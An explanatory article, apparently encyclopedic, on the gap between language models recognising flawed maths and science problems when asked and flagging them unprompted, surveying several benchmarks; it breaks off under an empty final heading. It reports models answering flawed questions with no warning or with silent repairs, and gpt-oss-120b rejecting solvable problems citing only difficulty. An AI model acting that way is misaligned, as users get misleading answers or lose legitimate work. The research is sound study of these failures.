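# Recognising a flawed problem when asked, and flagging it unasked, in language models

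## What is the difference between recognising a flaw when asked and raising it unasked?

Some of the questions people ask language models in mathematics, science and engineering have no valid answer, because a number is missing, two figures contradict each other, or the wording assumes something false. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model that can identify such a flaw when asked about it often doesn't mention it when asked only for the answer.

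Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, give a small example with GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. The question concerns a classifier, a program that sorts items into positives and negatives. The test data are balanced, meaning that half the items really are positive. The classifier's accuracy (the share of all items it sorts correctly) is 95%, its precision (the share of its positive labels that are right) is 90%, and its recall (the share of true positives it finds) is 85%. The task is to compute the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to respond, it put the numbers into the formula:

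F1 = (2 × 0.90 × 0.85) / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 0.874

When asked whether the question was problematic, GPT-4 replied that the three figures cannot all hold on a balanced dataset, and that any F1 derived from them is unreliable.

Counting the errors in a set of 100 items, 50 of them positive, confirms the objection. A recall of 85% means that the classifier finds 42.5 positives and misses 7.5 (the fractions are fine because only proportions matter). Those misses alone limit accuracy to 92.5%, below the stated 95%. A precision of 90% means that the 42.5 correct positive labels are 90% of all positive labels, so there are about 47.2 positive labels, of which 4.7 are wrong. Together with the misses, that makes about 12.2 errors, so the accuracy must be about 87.8%.

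The F1 formula doesn't use accuracy, so 0.874 is correct if the accuracy is a misprint. It is also correct if the word "balanced" is the mistake, because all three figures are consistent with roughly 20% positives. But if the accuracy and the balance are right, precision and recall must both be wrong, since neither value is compatible with 95% accuracy on balanced data, and the F1 would be about 0.95. The question doesn't include enough information to tell which of these happened, and an answer of 0.874 alone doesn't alert the reader to the inconsistency.

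### The terms

The F1 question is a *flawed problem*, meaning that it has no valid answer as stated, because its figures conflict. Ahn and colleagues collected more than 15,000 flawed questions from students for their benchmark, FaultyScience. Of these, 36% contain inconsistencies, 28% are nonsensical, 25% lack necessary information and 12% contain incorrect information. People can disagree about whether a question is flawed. Two trained annotators both judged only 2,610 of these questions to be flawed, while just one of the two judged the other 13,198 to be flawed. The 1,000 questions in the test set all come from the group on which both agreed.

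A *valid twin* is the sound version of a flawed problem, identical except for the datum or premise that was changed. Replacing 95% with 87.8% in the F1 question gives a valid twin, whose answer is 0.874. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, built 30 such pairs in mechanics. In one of them, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but never pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The valid twin includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the reading in the flawed version puts the same end 2.84 mm below its starting level. Twins show whether the model could have solved the problem at all. They also identify a model that calls every problem flawed, which would otherwise get a perfect score.

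A *solve prompt* asks for an answer without hinting that anything may be wrong. Ahn and colleagues used "Please answer the following question", followed by the problem. A *direct question* asks the model to judge the problem instead of solving it. They asked whether the problem had an issue that prevented a valid answer, and requested a yes or no with an explanation. *Spontaneous flagging* means saying that the problem is flawed in reply to a solve prompt, which GPT-4 failed to do when it returned 0.874. *Prompted recognition* means saying so in reply to a direct question, as GPT-4 did when it objected that the figures conflict. The term also covers saying so when told to check the problem for errors, although that is a somewhat different test because the model still has to solve the problem.

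Someone who already doubts the three percentages can ask GPT-4 about them and get a useful reply, but a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask and will get a warning only if the model gives one unprompted.

The *recognition gap* puts a number on the difference. For one model and one set of flawed problems:

recognition gap = rate of prompted recognition − rate of spontaneous flagging

On the F1 question alone, the gap is at its maximum, with one success out of one when the model is asked about the flaw and none when it isn't. Over the whole FaultyScience test set, GPT-4 scored 88.1% with the direct question and 34.9% with the solve prompt, a gap of 53.2 percentage points, though GPT-4 is now several generations old. The gap equals the share of problems that the model flags only when asked, minus the share that it flags only when not asked, so it can hide differences on individual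 problems. A model that caught ten problems when asked and a different ten when not asked would have a gap of zero.

The remaining terms describe what a model does with the answer. *Rejection* means marking the problem as unsolvable or flawed, or withholding the answer, whatever the accompanying text contains. In the F1 case, a reply of "cannot solve" with no number would be a rejection. Yang and Wang score their models this way because software that processes a reply may read only its status field, which is marked "solved" or "cannot solve".

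A model can flag a flaw without rejecting the problem, for example by pointing out that the percentages conflict and then giving 0.874 as the solution. It can also reject a flawed problem without flagging the flaw. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of Yang and Wang's 30 flawed problems, and each time the only reason it gave was that the answer was hard to compute by hand. It gave the same reason for rejecting 14 of the valid twins. Yang and Wang count every rejection of a valid twin as a *false alarm*. The clearest kind of false alarm is declaring a valid problem flawed, for instance by telling a user whose accuracy figure is 87.8% that the numbers cannot be right.

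A *repair* is an answer to a corrected version of the problem. A model might treat the 95% as a misprint, say so, and give 0.874. If it makes the same correction without telling the reader, the repair is silent. Ahn and colleagues found a clear example in a question about a robot arm that lifts gears weighing −2 kg and −5 kg, where the model gave a number of gears of each size as though the weights were positive. GPT-4's 0.874 is harder to classify, because it could be a silent repair or the result of filling in a formula without comparing the figures, and the answer would look the same either way. With Yang and Wang's problems, readers can often tell the two apart by checking the numbers in a reply against both the corrected problem and the impossible state.

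These distinctions affect the published scores a good deal. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, illustrate their benchmark with a problem about a library of 50 books, half of them in English and the rest in German or Spanish. One sentence puts the German share at 10% and a later one at 20%. A model that points out the contradiction, adopts the later figure and answers "15 Spanish books" succeeds by their definition, which requires only a valid criticism of the premises. Ahn and colleagues would count the same reply as a failure, because their criterion also rules out a substantive answer that assumes corrected premises. Under Yang and Wang's rule, it would be a missed rejection if its status were "solved". So a low score on one of these benchmarks may mean that the model never mentioned the flaw, or that it mentioned the flaw and helped anyway.

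### Where the distinction came from

The observation goes back at least to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Kevin Lacker found that it answered absurd questions without objecting, for example by giving the number of eyes the sun has as one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added a short introduction before the questions that told the model to answer "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples. The blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* extended this prompt and tested it on more questions. GPT-3 now caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions, so its earlier answers did not show that it couldn't tell nonsense from sense. It also dismissed 7 of 36 sensible questions, including a request for the address of San Francisco City Hall.

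Those false alarms became the basis of an objection. A LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, made a similar case for GPT-3 with a similar prompt. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He wrote a version of the prompt that also allowed "I don't know", and tried it on meaningful questions that people are unlikely to ask. When he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, GPT-3 replied "yo be real", although the question has a simple answer: no, there are nine muses and eight planets. Davis judged that the model did better than chance but was not reliable, and acknowledged that his sample was very small.

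*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, studied flaws in answers, whereas the later work studies flaws in questions. The researchers trained models both to judge whether an answer contained a flaw and to write a criticism of it. To compare the two abilities, they had the model generate two answers to a task, picked the better one using its yes-or-no judgment, picked again using how severe a human found its written criticisms, and compared the quality of the two picks. On summarising a passage, the yes-or-no judgment chose better, and the difference did not shrink as models grew. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models do not articulate all the problems they "know about" (their quotation marks). On adding six-digit numbers and on a reading-comprehension test, however, the written criticisms did better.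 Their gap is also not quite the recognition gap, because they requested the criticism as well as the judgment. They measured whether a model can put a fault into words when asked, and a model that can do so may still not volunteer it.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, came closer to the present form of the question. They studied false-premise questions, which ask for details about something that isn't true. For example, "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes that the sun has eyes, whereas "Does the sun have eyes?" asks whether it does. This change of wording turns a solve prompt into a direct question, and Hu and colleagues tried both kinds on the large models of the day in a pilot experiment. GPT-3 answered yes when asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, but no when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

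Hu and colleagues write that every model answered the questions about the premises correctly, but their table shows an exception. A smaller model named MACAW replied that tigers do lay eggs, so it may have lacked the relevant knowledge. The pilot presented illustrative cases without rates, and it was soon out of date. A footnote says that ChatGPT already handled these questions satisfactorily, perhaps because its training data included similar ones. Their method of pairing questions has lasted. Annotators wrote 2,365 false-premise questions and edited each one as little as possible to make its premise true, which is the same idea as the valid twin.

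Li and colleagues moved the comparison to mathematics, testing 15 models on 1,200 base problems, each in three versions: sound, flawed, and flawed with an instruction to check the premises. Their rates of "proactive" and "assisted" critique correspond to spontaneous flagging and prompted recognition here. Ahn and colleagues write that earlier studies of flawed premises did not examine whether models could recognise the flaws when asked for a judgment. That is a little unfair to Hu and colleagues' pilot, which did so on a small scale. FaultyScience did extend the comparison to a far larger set of questions across the sciences, using errors supplied by students rather than planted in sound problems by the researchers.

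## How large is the gap, and do recent models still show it?

Among models released between 2023 and spring 2025, the measured gap ranged from 26 to 84 percentage points. The strongest models of autumn 2026 do much better on at least one kind of flawed problem. In the latest test, three of them rejected all 30 hard mechanics problems without being told that the problems might be flawed. However, none of the three caught every flaw in an easier set, and some slightly older models failed to reject most of the hard problems.

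### Science questions from students

Ahn and colleagues gathered the FaultyScience questions from about 100 undergraduate and graduate students through courses that team members taught. They asked for science questions with errors people make naturally, such as a wrong premise or a missing condition, and not for trick questions meant to fool a model. They then removed questions that weren't scientific or were obviously flawed, such as garbled text, and gave priority to questions that look solvable at first. Two annotators judged the rest, and the team discarded another 2,183 questions that both considered unsuitable. Errors that students write on request may still differ from errors they make by accident. For example, one question has a robot arm lifting gears of negative weight, which doesn't look like an accidental error.

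The team drew 125 test questions at random from each of eight disciplines. Four models answered all 1,000 under three prompts: the plain solve prompt, the direct question, and the solve prompt with a hint. The hint told the model to state what prevents a valid answer if it could not answer because of issues in the question. The table gives the percentage of flawed questions each model recognised, and the gap between the direct question and the plain solve prompt.

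| Model | Solve prompt | Solve prompt with hint | Direct question | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 | 53.2 |

Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was the best of the four models at recognising flaws when asked, but almost the worst at flagging them unasked. GPT-4 recognised fewer flaws when asked but flagged them unasked about three times as often as Qwen2.5-72B. A model's score on the direct question therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will flag flaws unasked. The hint improved every model's score, but none reached 50%.

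These gaps are probably somewhat overestimated. Under the solve prompt, a model that pointed out the flaw and then answered a corrected version of the question got no credit, whereas the direct question asked only for a verdict and a reason. The test set also has no valid versions of the flawed problems, so it can't be used to identify a model that tends to say yes whenever it is asked if something is wrong.

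In another respect, the gap understates how much GPT-4's behaviour changed with the prompt. Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies in which the model objected when asked directly but gave an ordinary answer to the solve prompt. If all of these pairs come from the test set, GPT-4 would have flagged 235 of the 881 flaws it recognised when asked under the solve prompt too. It flagged 349 questions under the solve prompt in total, so it would have flagged the other 114 only under that prompt. The gap of 53 points would then be the difference between the 65% of questions flagged only when asked and the 11% flagged only under the solve prompt.

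GPT-4's rate under the solve prompt also varied widely by subject. It was 58.4% in engineering and 56.0% in social science, but 18.4% in physics and 7.2% in computer science. A test set with a different mix of subjects would have given a quite different overall rate.

### Errors planted in mathematics problems

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, PCBench, by inserting errors into sound mathematics problems. The problems came from three levels: grade-school word problems, questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, and hard competition problems. GPT-4.1 listed the premises of each problem and then introduced one of four types of error. The benchmark has 100 problems for each combination of level and error type, or 1,200 in total.

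Two of the error types produce flawed problems in the usual sense. In one, a new statement contradicts a given fact, as with the two percentages for German books in the library problem. In the other, the new statement is a false conclusion that conflicts with several given facts taken together, so noticing it takes some reasoning.

In the remaining two types, the original problem is sound. In one, the model has to continue a partial solution that contains a mistake. In the other, it sees a faulty worked solution and then a new, related question. Both have a valid answer, so half of PCBench measures whether a model objects to somebody else's working. Models were worst at objecting when they had to continue a faulty solution. DeepSeek-V3 flagged more than 55% of the direct contradictions but only 40.5% of the benchmark as a whole.

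The researchers compared replies to the solve prompt with and without an added instruction to check the premises. OpenAI's o3-mini model scored the replies. In the table, "reasoning" marks models that write out long working before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning | Solve prompt (%) | With check instruction (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 40.5 | 68.8 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 38.2 | 77.9 | 39.7 |
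| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 36.2 | 69.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | yes | 35.3 | 70.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | yes | 32.4 | 60.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 28.2 | 73.2 | 45.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no | 27.2 | 53.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | yes | 26.8 | 57.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 24.8 | 61.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | no | 24.7 | 70.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 20.6 | 59.9 | 39.3 |
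| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 19.6 | 67.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini | yes | 14.4 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | no | 11.0 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| o4-mini | yes | 4.0 | 74.2 | 70.2 |

The extreme case is o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It had the second-highest rate of flagging errors when told to check for them, and by far the lowest when not told. DeepSeek-V3, which does no extended reasoning, flagged the most errors without being told to.

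Li and colleagues found no consistent link between reasoning ability and spontaneous flagging, and their figures for individual model families support this. The Qwen3 models can run with extended reasoning on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. Turning it on raised spontaneous flagging by 6 to 11 points at each of the three sizes, but changed the rate with the check instruction by less than 3 points. In contrast, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spontaneously flagged less than half as many errors as V3. Something else about how companies train these models presumably matters more than extended reasoning.

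Larger models didn't close the gap either. With reasoning off, the rate with the check instruction rose by 10 points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, but the spontaneous rate rose by only 4, so the gap grew. DeepSeek-V3's spontaneous rate also fell with difficulty, from about 48% on the grade-school problems to 29% on the competition problems, the best result of any model at that level.

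All of these models are now old, so FaultyScience and PCBench show how large the gap was but provide little evidence about the systems people use in late 2026.

### Mechanics problems and the models of 2026

Yang and Wang tested 14 models, including the current flagships of Anthropic and OpenAI, between 28 September and 1 October 2026. They also changed how problems qualify as flawed by using mechanics, where a calculation can prove that the situation in a problem cannot exist. Annotators can be wrong when they call a question unanswerable, and the two FaultyScience annotators disagreed about most of the questions their team kept.

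The 30 pairs come from five families, with six pairs in each. The flawed problems contain:

- a two-span beam under more than its collapse load;
- a beam on a bed with a gauge reading that contradicts the uplift (the example described earlier);
- a curved strip that is supposed to snap from one shape to another but is too flat to do so;
- a turbine disc in a spin test above its burst speed;
- a disc that is supposedly still tight on its shaft after a spin test has loosened it.

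The turbine disc is a good illustration of how such a proof works. Rotation pulls the disc outwards, and tension around its circumference holds it together. The metal can supply only so much tension before it yields. Take a disc of uniform thickness with inner radius *a*, outer radius *b*, density *ρ* and yield stress *Y*, spinning at angular speed *ω*. The force balance that Yang and Wang use then implies a limit:

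ρω²(b³ − a³)/3 + kbω² ≤ Y(b − a)

The first term is the load from the disc's own mass. The second is the load from the blades, which pull on the rim with a stress of *kω²*. The right-hand side is the maximum load the metal can resist. Both loads grow with the square of the speed while the resistance stays fixed, so above a certain speed the loads exceed the resistance. The flawed problem gives a test speed above this limit and asks what stresses remain in the disc afterwards, even though the disc would no longer be intact.

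The disc grips the shaft because its hole is slightly too small, and the spin test permanently widens the hole. In the flawed problems, the original overlap between disc and shaft is only 70% to 85% of the widening, so subtracting the widening from the overlap proves that the disc must end up loose.

Yang and Wang wrote two solvers for every problem, using different numerical methods, and kept the problem only if the solvers agreed to one part in a million on each graded answer. Both solvers assume the same physical model, so neither would expose a mistake in it. To catch such mistakes, they also ran OpenSees, an independent program for simulating structures, on three of the five families, where it confirmed every planted flaw. The other two families, the turbine disc and the disc on the shaft, have no such independent check.

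The prompt told the model to act as a mechanical engineer and did not warn it that the problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", so a model could reject a problem within the required format. That may make objecting a little easier than under a prompt that only asks for a solution. Yang and Wang also used 25 separate sound problems from the same families to measure solving ability, and 20 more pairs of flawed and sound problems on single topics in mechanics. The table gives the counts from each model's first run.

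| Model | Sound problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | False alarms (of 30) | Single-topic flawed problems rejected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 | 13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 | 14 |
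| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 | not run |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

(Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable are Anthropic's Claude models, and the Gemini models are Google's.)

Across the 14 models, those that solved more sound problems tended to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. But models with similar solving scores can reject very different numbers of flawed problems. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 sound problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, whereas Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

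Difficulty was not the main reason GPT-5.5 rejected flawed problems. It solved 18 of the 30 valid twins and rejected the flawed version of 16 of those. Opus 4.8 solved 25 valid twins but rejected the flawed version of only 5 of those. GPT-5.5 also raised only one false alarm, and 26 of its 28 rejections named the planted flaw.

The counts need some caution because the 30 problems come from only five families, each repeating one kind of flaw with different numbers. A model's results can vary widely between families. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every problem with an overspeeding turbine disc or a false gauge reading, but none with a loosened disc. Sonnet 5 is at a particular disadvantage because Yang and Wang kept most of the families after seeing it fail trial problems from them. Some counts are also unstable, especially Opus 5's, which later fell to 12 on the same 30 problems.

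The results on single-topic problems are more worrying for the strongest models. These problems cover subjects such as buckling columns, notched shafts and trusses, and their flaws include missing data, contradictory data and false premises. Most of the models solved nearly all of the sound problems in this set. Without a warning, Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the 20 flawed problems and GPT-6-Astra rejected 16, while Opus 5, which had solved all 25 of the harder sound problems, rejected only 8. With an explicit warning, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 20, so the best models of 2026 still show gaps of 10 and 20 percentage points, respectively.

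GPT-6-Astra did better on the harder set, possibly because the working for a harder problem often exposes the flaw. A model that calculates the beam's uplift, for example, gets a number that contradicts the gauge reading. If a solution never uses the faulty premise, the working won't expose the flaw. Yang and Wang's data can't show whether this explanation is right, because the two sets differ in the kinds of flaw they contain as well as in difficulty.

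### Ill-posed questions in research mathematics

Near-perfect scores on mechanics problems don't guarantee similar results in other subjects. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of new mathematics problems, many at graduate or research level, commissioned from mathematicians and students. It includes 99 questions that failed the project's quality control because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. Contributors had submitted these questions as sound, so the flaws are more natural than errors inserted deliberately, and probably harder to spot.

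A reply succeeds only if it says that the question is underspecified or has no well-defined answer as written. A refusal that doesn't address the mathematics counts as a failure. Eleven models tried each question three times. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest average, at 49.5%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 both scored 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B 2.7%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores reflect the leading models of late 2025 and early 2026.

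Son and colleagues did not also ask the models directly whether each question was flawed, so their results do not give a recognition gap. They do show a similar inconsistency across the three attempts at each question. GPT-5 pointed out the flaw in 43.1% of its attempts, but did so at least once on 61.6% of the questions. For GLM-5 the figures are 49.5% and 73.7%. The two percentages would be equal if a model either always or never caught the flaw in a given question. So on many questions the models were able to point out the flaw but did so in only some attempts, even though the prompt was the same.

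More computation helped gpt-oss-120b solve sound problems but didn't reliably help it object to ill-posed ones. The researchers gave the model a higher reasoning setting and then a higher output limit. The share of the hardest sound problems that it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5% and then to 29.7%. The share of ill-posed questions that it objected to at least once in three attempts fell from 60.6% to 52.5%, then rose to 55.6%. In PCBench, too, getting better at solving problems did not bring a matching improvement in objecting to flawed ones.

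### Why rates from different benchmarks do not compare

Gpt-oss-120b performed very differently on Son and colleagues' test and Yang and Wang's, though both used the medium reasoning setting. It averaged 43.8% on Son and colleagues' ill-posed mathematics questions, second only to GLM-5. On Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, all ten of its rejections cited only the difficulty of the calculation, so Son and colleagues would have scored each as a failure.

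GPT-5.5 shows a similar contrast. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, books, news, products and local businesses. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue has no information about type size. GPT-5.5 pointed out the flaw in 59.6% of the requests, although it rejected 93% of the flawed mechanics problems. The order of the models also changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the recommendation requests, at 60.0%, but rejected six fewer of the flawed mechanics problems.

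Part of the explanation is that the flaws differ. A missing entry in a catalogue, a burst turbine disc and a gap in a research-level problem require different knowledge to spot, and Chen and colleagues found that models did worst on requests that left out necessary information. How researchers select the flaws matters too. Ahn and colleagues removed the obvious ones, Son and colleagues used ones that the question's own author had missed, and Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write the flawed requests, then tested both models on them.

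Different scoring rules also widen the differences between the rates, as the library problem showed. A model that always pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and marked it as solved could score 100% on PCBench and zero on both FaultyScience and Yang and Wang's test.

Gaps are even harder to compare than rates, because they also depend on which prompt the researchers compare unprompted flagging with. Qwen2.5-72B's gap on FaultyScience is 84 points when the comparison is with the direct question, but 29 when it is with the hint. PCBench has no direct question, and its higher figure comes from models that were told to check the problem but still had to solve it. The drop from 84 points for Qwen2.5-72B on FaultyScience to 45 for Qwen3-235B on PCBench is therefore no evidence that the newer model had improved.

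## Does recognising a flaw when asked show that the model knew?

Recognising a flaw when asked is only partial evidence that the model knew about it. Ahn and colleagues conclude that lack of knowledge is not why models answer flawed questions, because the same models can mostly identify the flaws when asked. This is convincing for the F1 question, where GPT-4 named a contradiction that anyone can confirm by counting errors. But a high rate of "yes, there is an issue" over a whole benchmark can also occur because the model says yes too easily, the marking is lenient, or the run is unrepresentative.

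The word "knew" is also ambiguous. GPT-4 may have detected the conflict between the percentages while computing the F1 score and left it out of the reply, or it may never have compared them until the direct question prompted it to. A correct answer to the direct question doesn't show which happened, because the model gives it in a new reply with a different task. At best, it shows that the model could have found the flaw if it had checked for one. Probes of a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, are a more direct test of whether it detected the flaw during the original task.

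### A leading question

Ahn and colleagues put their direct question only to flawed problems, so a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can separate a model's ability to spot flaws from its tendency to object. It requires both the hit rate, which is the share of flawed problems that the model calls flawed, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of valid problems that it calls flawed. The theory assumes that every problem produces some internal signal that it is flawed, which varies in strength from problem to problem but is stronger on average for flawed ones. The model objects when the signal exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

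In the simplest version, the impressions from flawed problems and from valid ones follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means that the model is equally likely to call a problem flawed whether it is valid or flawed. If the model becomes more willing to object, its criterion falls and both rates rise, but d′ stays the same.

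The table combines Qwen2.5-72B's two measured hit rates on FaultyScience with false-alarm rates that are purely hypothetical, since nobody measured them.

| Prompt | Hit rate (measured) | False-alarm rate (hypothetical) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 95% | 50% | 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 |
| Solve prompt | 10.8% | 0.2% | −1.24 + 2.88 = 1.64 |

If these were the real false-alarm rates, Qwen2.5-72B would distinguish flawed questions from valid ones equally well under both prompts, and the whole 84-point gap would come from a change in how readily it objects.

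The model would still have some ability to tell flawed questions from valid ones. With a d′ of 1.64, a randomly chosen flawed question would seem more likely to be flawed than a randomly chosen valid one about 88% of the time. But a "yes" would be weak evidence that a particular question was flawed, because on a test with equal numbers of flawed and valid questions, about a third of the model's "yes" answers would be wrong. If its false-alarm rate with the direct question were 5% instead of 50%, d′ would be 3.29 and only one "yes" in 20 would be wrong. The published score would be 95% in either case.

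A test must also measure the false-alarm rate under the solve prompt, which is hard if the rate is very low. At 0.2%, a test with 1,000 valid questions would produce two false alarms on average and have about a 14% chance of producing none. GPT-4's smaller gap (88.1% when asked, 34.9% unasked) would be easier to examine. Suppose again that it would call half of all valid questions flawed when asked. If its sensitivity were the same under the solve prompt, it would object to about 6% of valid questions unasked, or roughly 60 in 1,000, which a test could easily detect.

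### What models say about valid problems

In the early GPT-3 test, the model caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and dismissed 7 of 36 sensible ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.4. This figure is rough because the test had so few questions, but it supports the view that GPT-3 was doing more than objecting at random.

The next benchmark, FaultyMath, doesn't provide the missing rate for mathematics, because all 363 of its problems are flawed. *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, by Rahman, Ye and colleagues, describes the dataset as balanced, but this refers to the mix of mathematical subjects. One problem is to find two consecutive positive even numbers whose squares differ by 58. No such numbers exist, because the squares of *x* and *x* + 2 differ by 4*x* + 4, which is a multiple of 4, and 58 isn't.

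Rahman and colleagues controlled for a preference for the word "yes". They asked ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, whether each flawed problem was "false and unsolvable", and then whether it was "valid and solvable". The models had to answer in one word, and the correct answer was yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that always said yes would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. The table gives the percentage of flaws each model recognised.

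| Model | Solve prompt | "False and unsolvable?" | "Valid and solvable?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.3 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4 | 31.4 | 25.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 29.5 | 16.3 | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 27.8 | 29.2 | 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 23.7 | 13.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 30.3 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 11.8 | 22.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 10.2 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.2 | 20.7 | 27.3 |
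| InternLM2-Math-20B | 5.0 | 32.0 | 9.4 |

InternLM2-Math did much better when the right answer was "yes", while GPT-4 did better when it was "no". Most of the models also tended to call the problems valid, however the question was worded.

With the first wording, GPT-4, Qwen1.5-72B, Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-V2 recognised fewer flaws when asked than when told to solve the problem, so their recognition gap was negative. GPT-4's 25% was also far below its 88% on FaultyScience. The one-word limit is a likely reason, because it left the models no room to work through the problem. In the even-numbers example, the conflict appears only after some algebra. GPT-4 had a further disadvantage, because Rahman and colleagues kept only problems whose flaw GPT-4 reported missing until it was given an explanation. Still, the result suggests that recognising a flaw when asked often depends on working it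 out after the question is put.

Swapping the wording doesn't show how often a model would call a valid problem flawed, but the way Rahman and colleagues built the dataset gives a hint. GPT-4 rewrote 2,000 sound problems to make them unsolvable and explained each supposed flaw. It then tried to solve the new problems, was shown the explanations, and judged each problem. It classed 635 as flawed problems whose flaw it had missed at first, but human annotators found that 272 of these (43%) were solvable. In those cases, GPT-4 had accepted a flaw that wasn't there. The 43% isn't a false-alarm rate, because nobody counted the solvable problems among the other 1,365. An explanation of why a problem is unsolvable is also far more leading than a plain question.

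When Rahman and colleagues added a hint that the problem might be false and unsolvable, recognition rose to between 59% and 96%. Llama 3 70B went from 7% to 79%. The test included no valid problems, so there is no way to know how much of the rise came from models agreeing with the hint. With the opposite hint, that the problem was valid and solvable, six of the ten models recognised more flaws than they did with no hint, and the largest fall was 3.3 points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that this hint easily misled the models. Models that believed whatever the prompt implied should have done much worse. Perhaps any mention of solvability leads some models to check.

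Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) built *MathClean*, a benchmark that includes valid problems, unlike FaultyScience and FaultyMath. Models have to tell 2,000 correct mathematics questions from 2,000 erroneous ones. The researchers conclude that even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the strongest reasoning models at the time, performed poorly on the benchmark, which also asks models to judge worked answers. This should lower confidence in the high scores on FaultyScience when models are asked directly about flaws. However, some of the errors in MathClean are debatable, because they include grammatical mistakes and irrelevant information, which needn't prevent an answer. In one question, Sam completes 1.5 more skips than Jeff, which is unrealistic, but the requested average is still easy to compute. Models are also only asked to judge the questions, so the benchmark can't show whether they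 would object while solving them.

There is better evidence for the models of 2026, although it concerns errors in solutions. Yang and Wang gave 13 models 21 pairs of worked mechanics solutions, each with one sound solution and one containing a wrong step. Seven models detected all 21 errors with no false alarms. They included Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which had rejected only 6 and 5 of the 20 single-topic flawed problems when nobody warned them. These two models can clearly find faults in worked solutions on request without objecting to everything, but this doesn't show that they could find every false premise in a problem.

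For some models, though, the concern about willingness is justified. When Yang and Wang warned gpt-oss-120b about possible flaws, it rejected eight more of the 20 flawed single-topic problems but also eight more of the 20 valid ones. Opus 5, when warned, rejected nine more flawed problems and no valid ones.

### Different marking for different prompts

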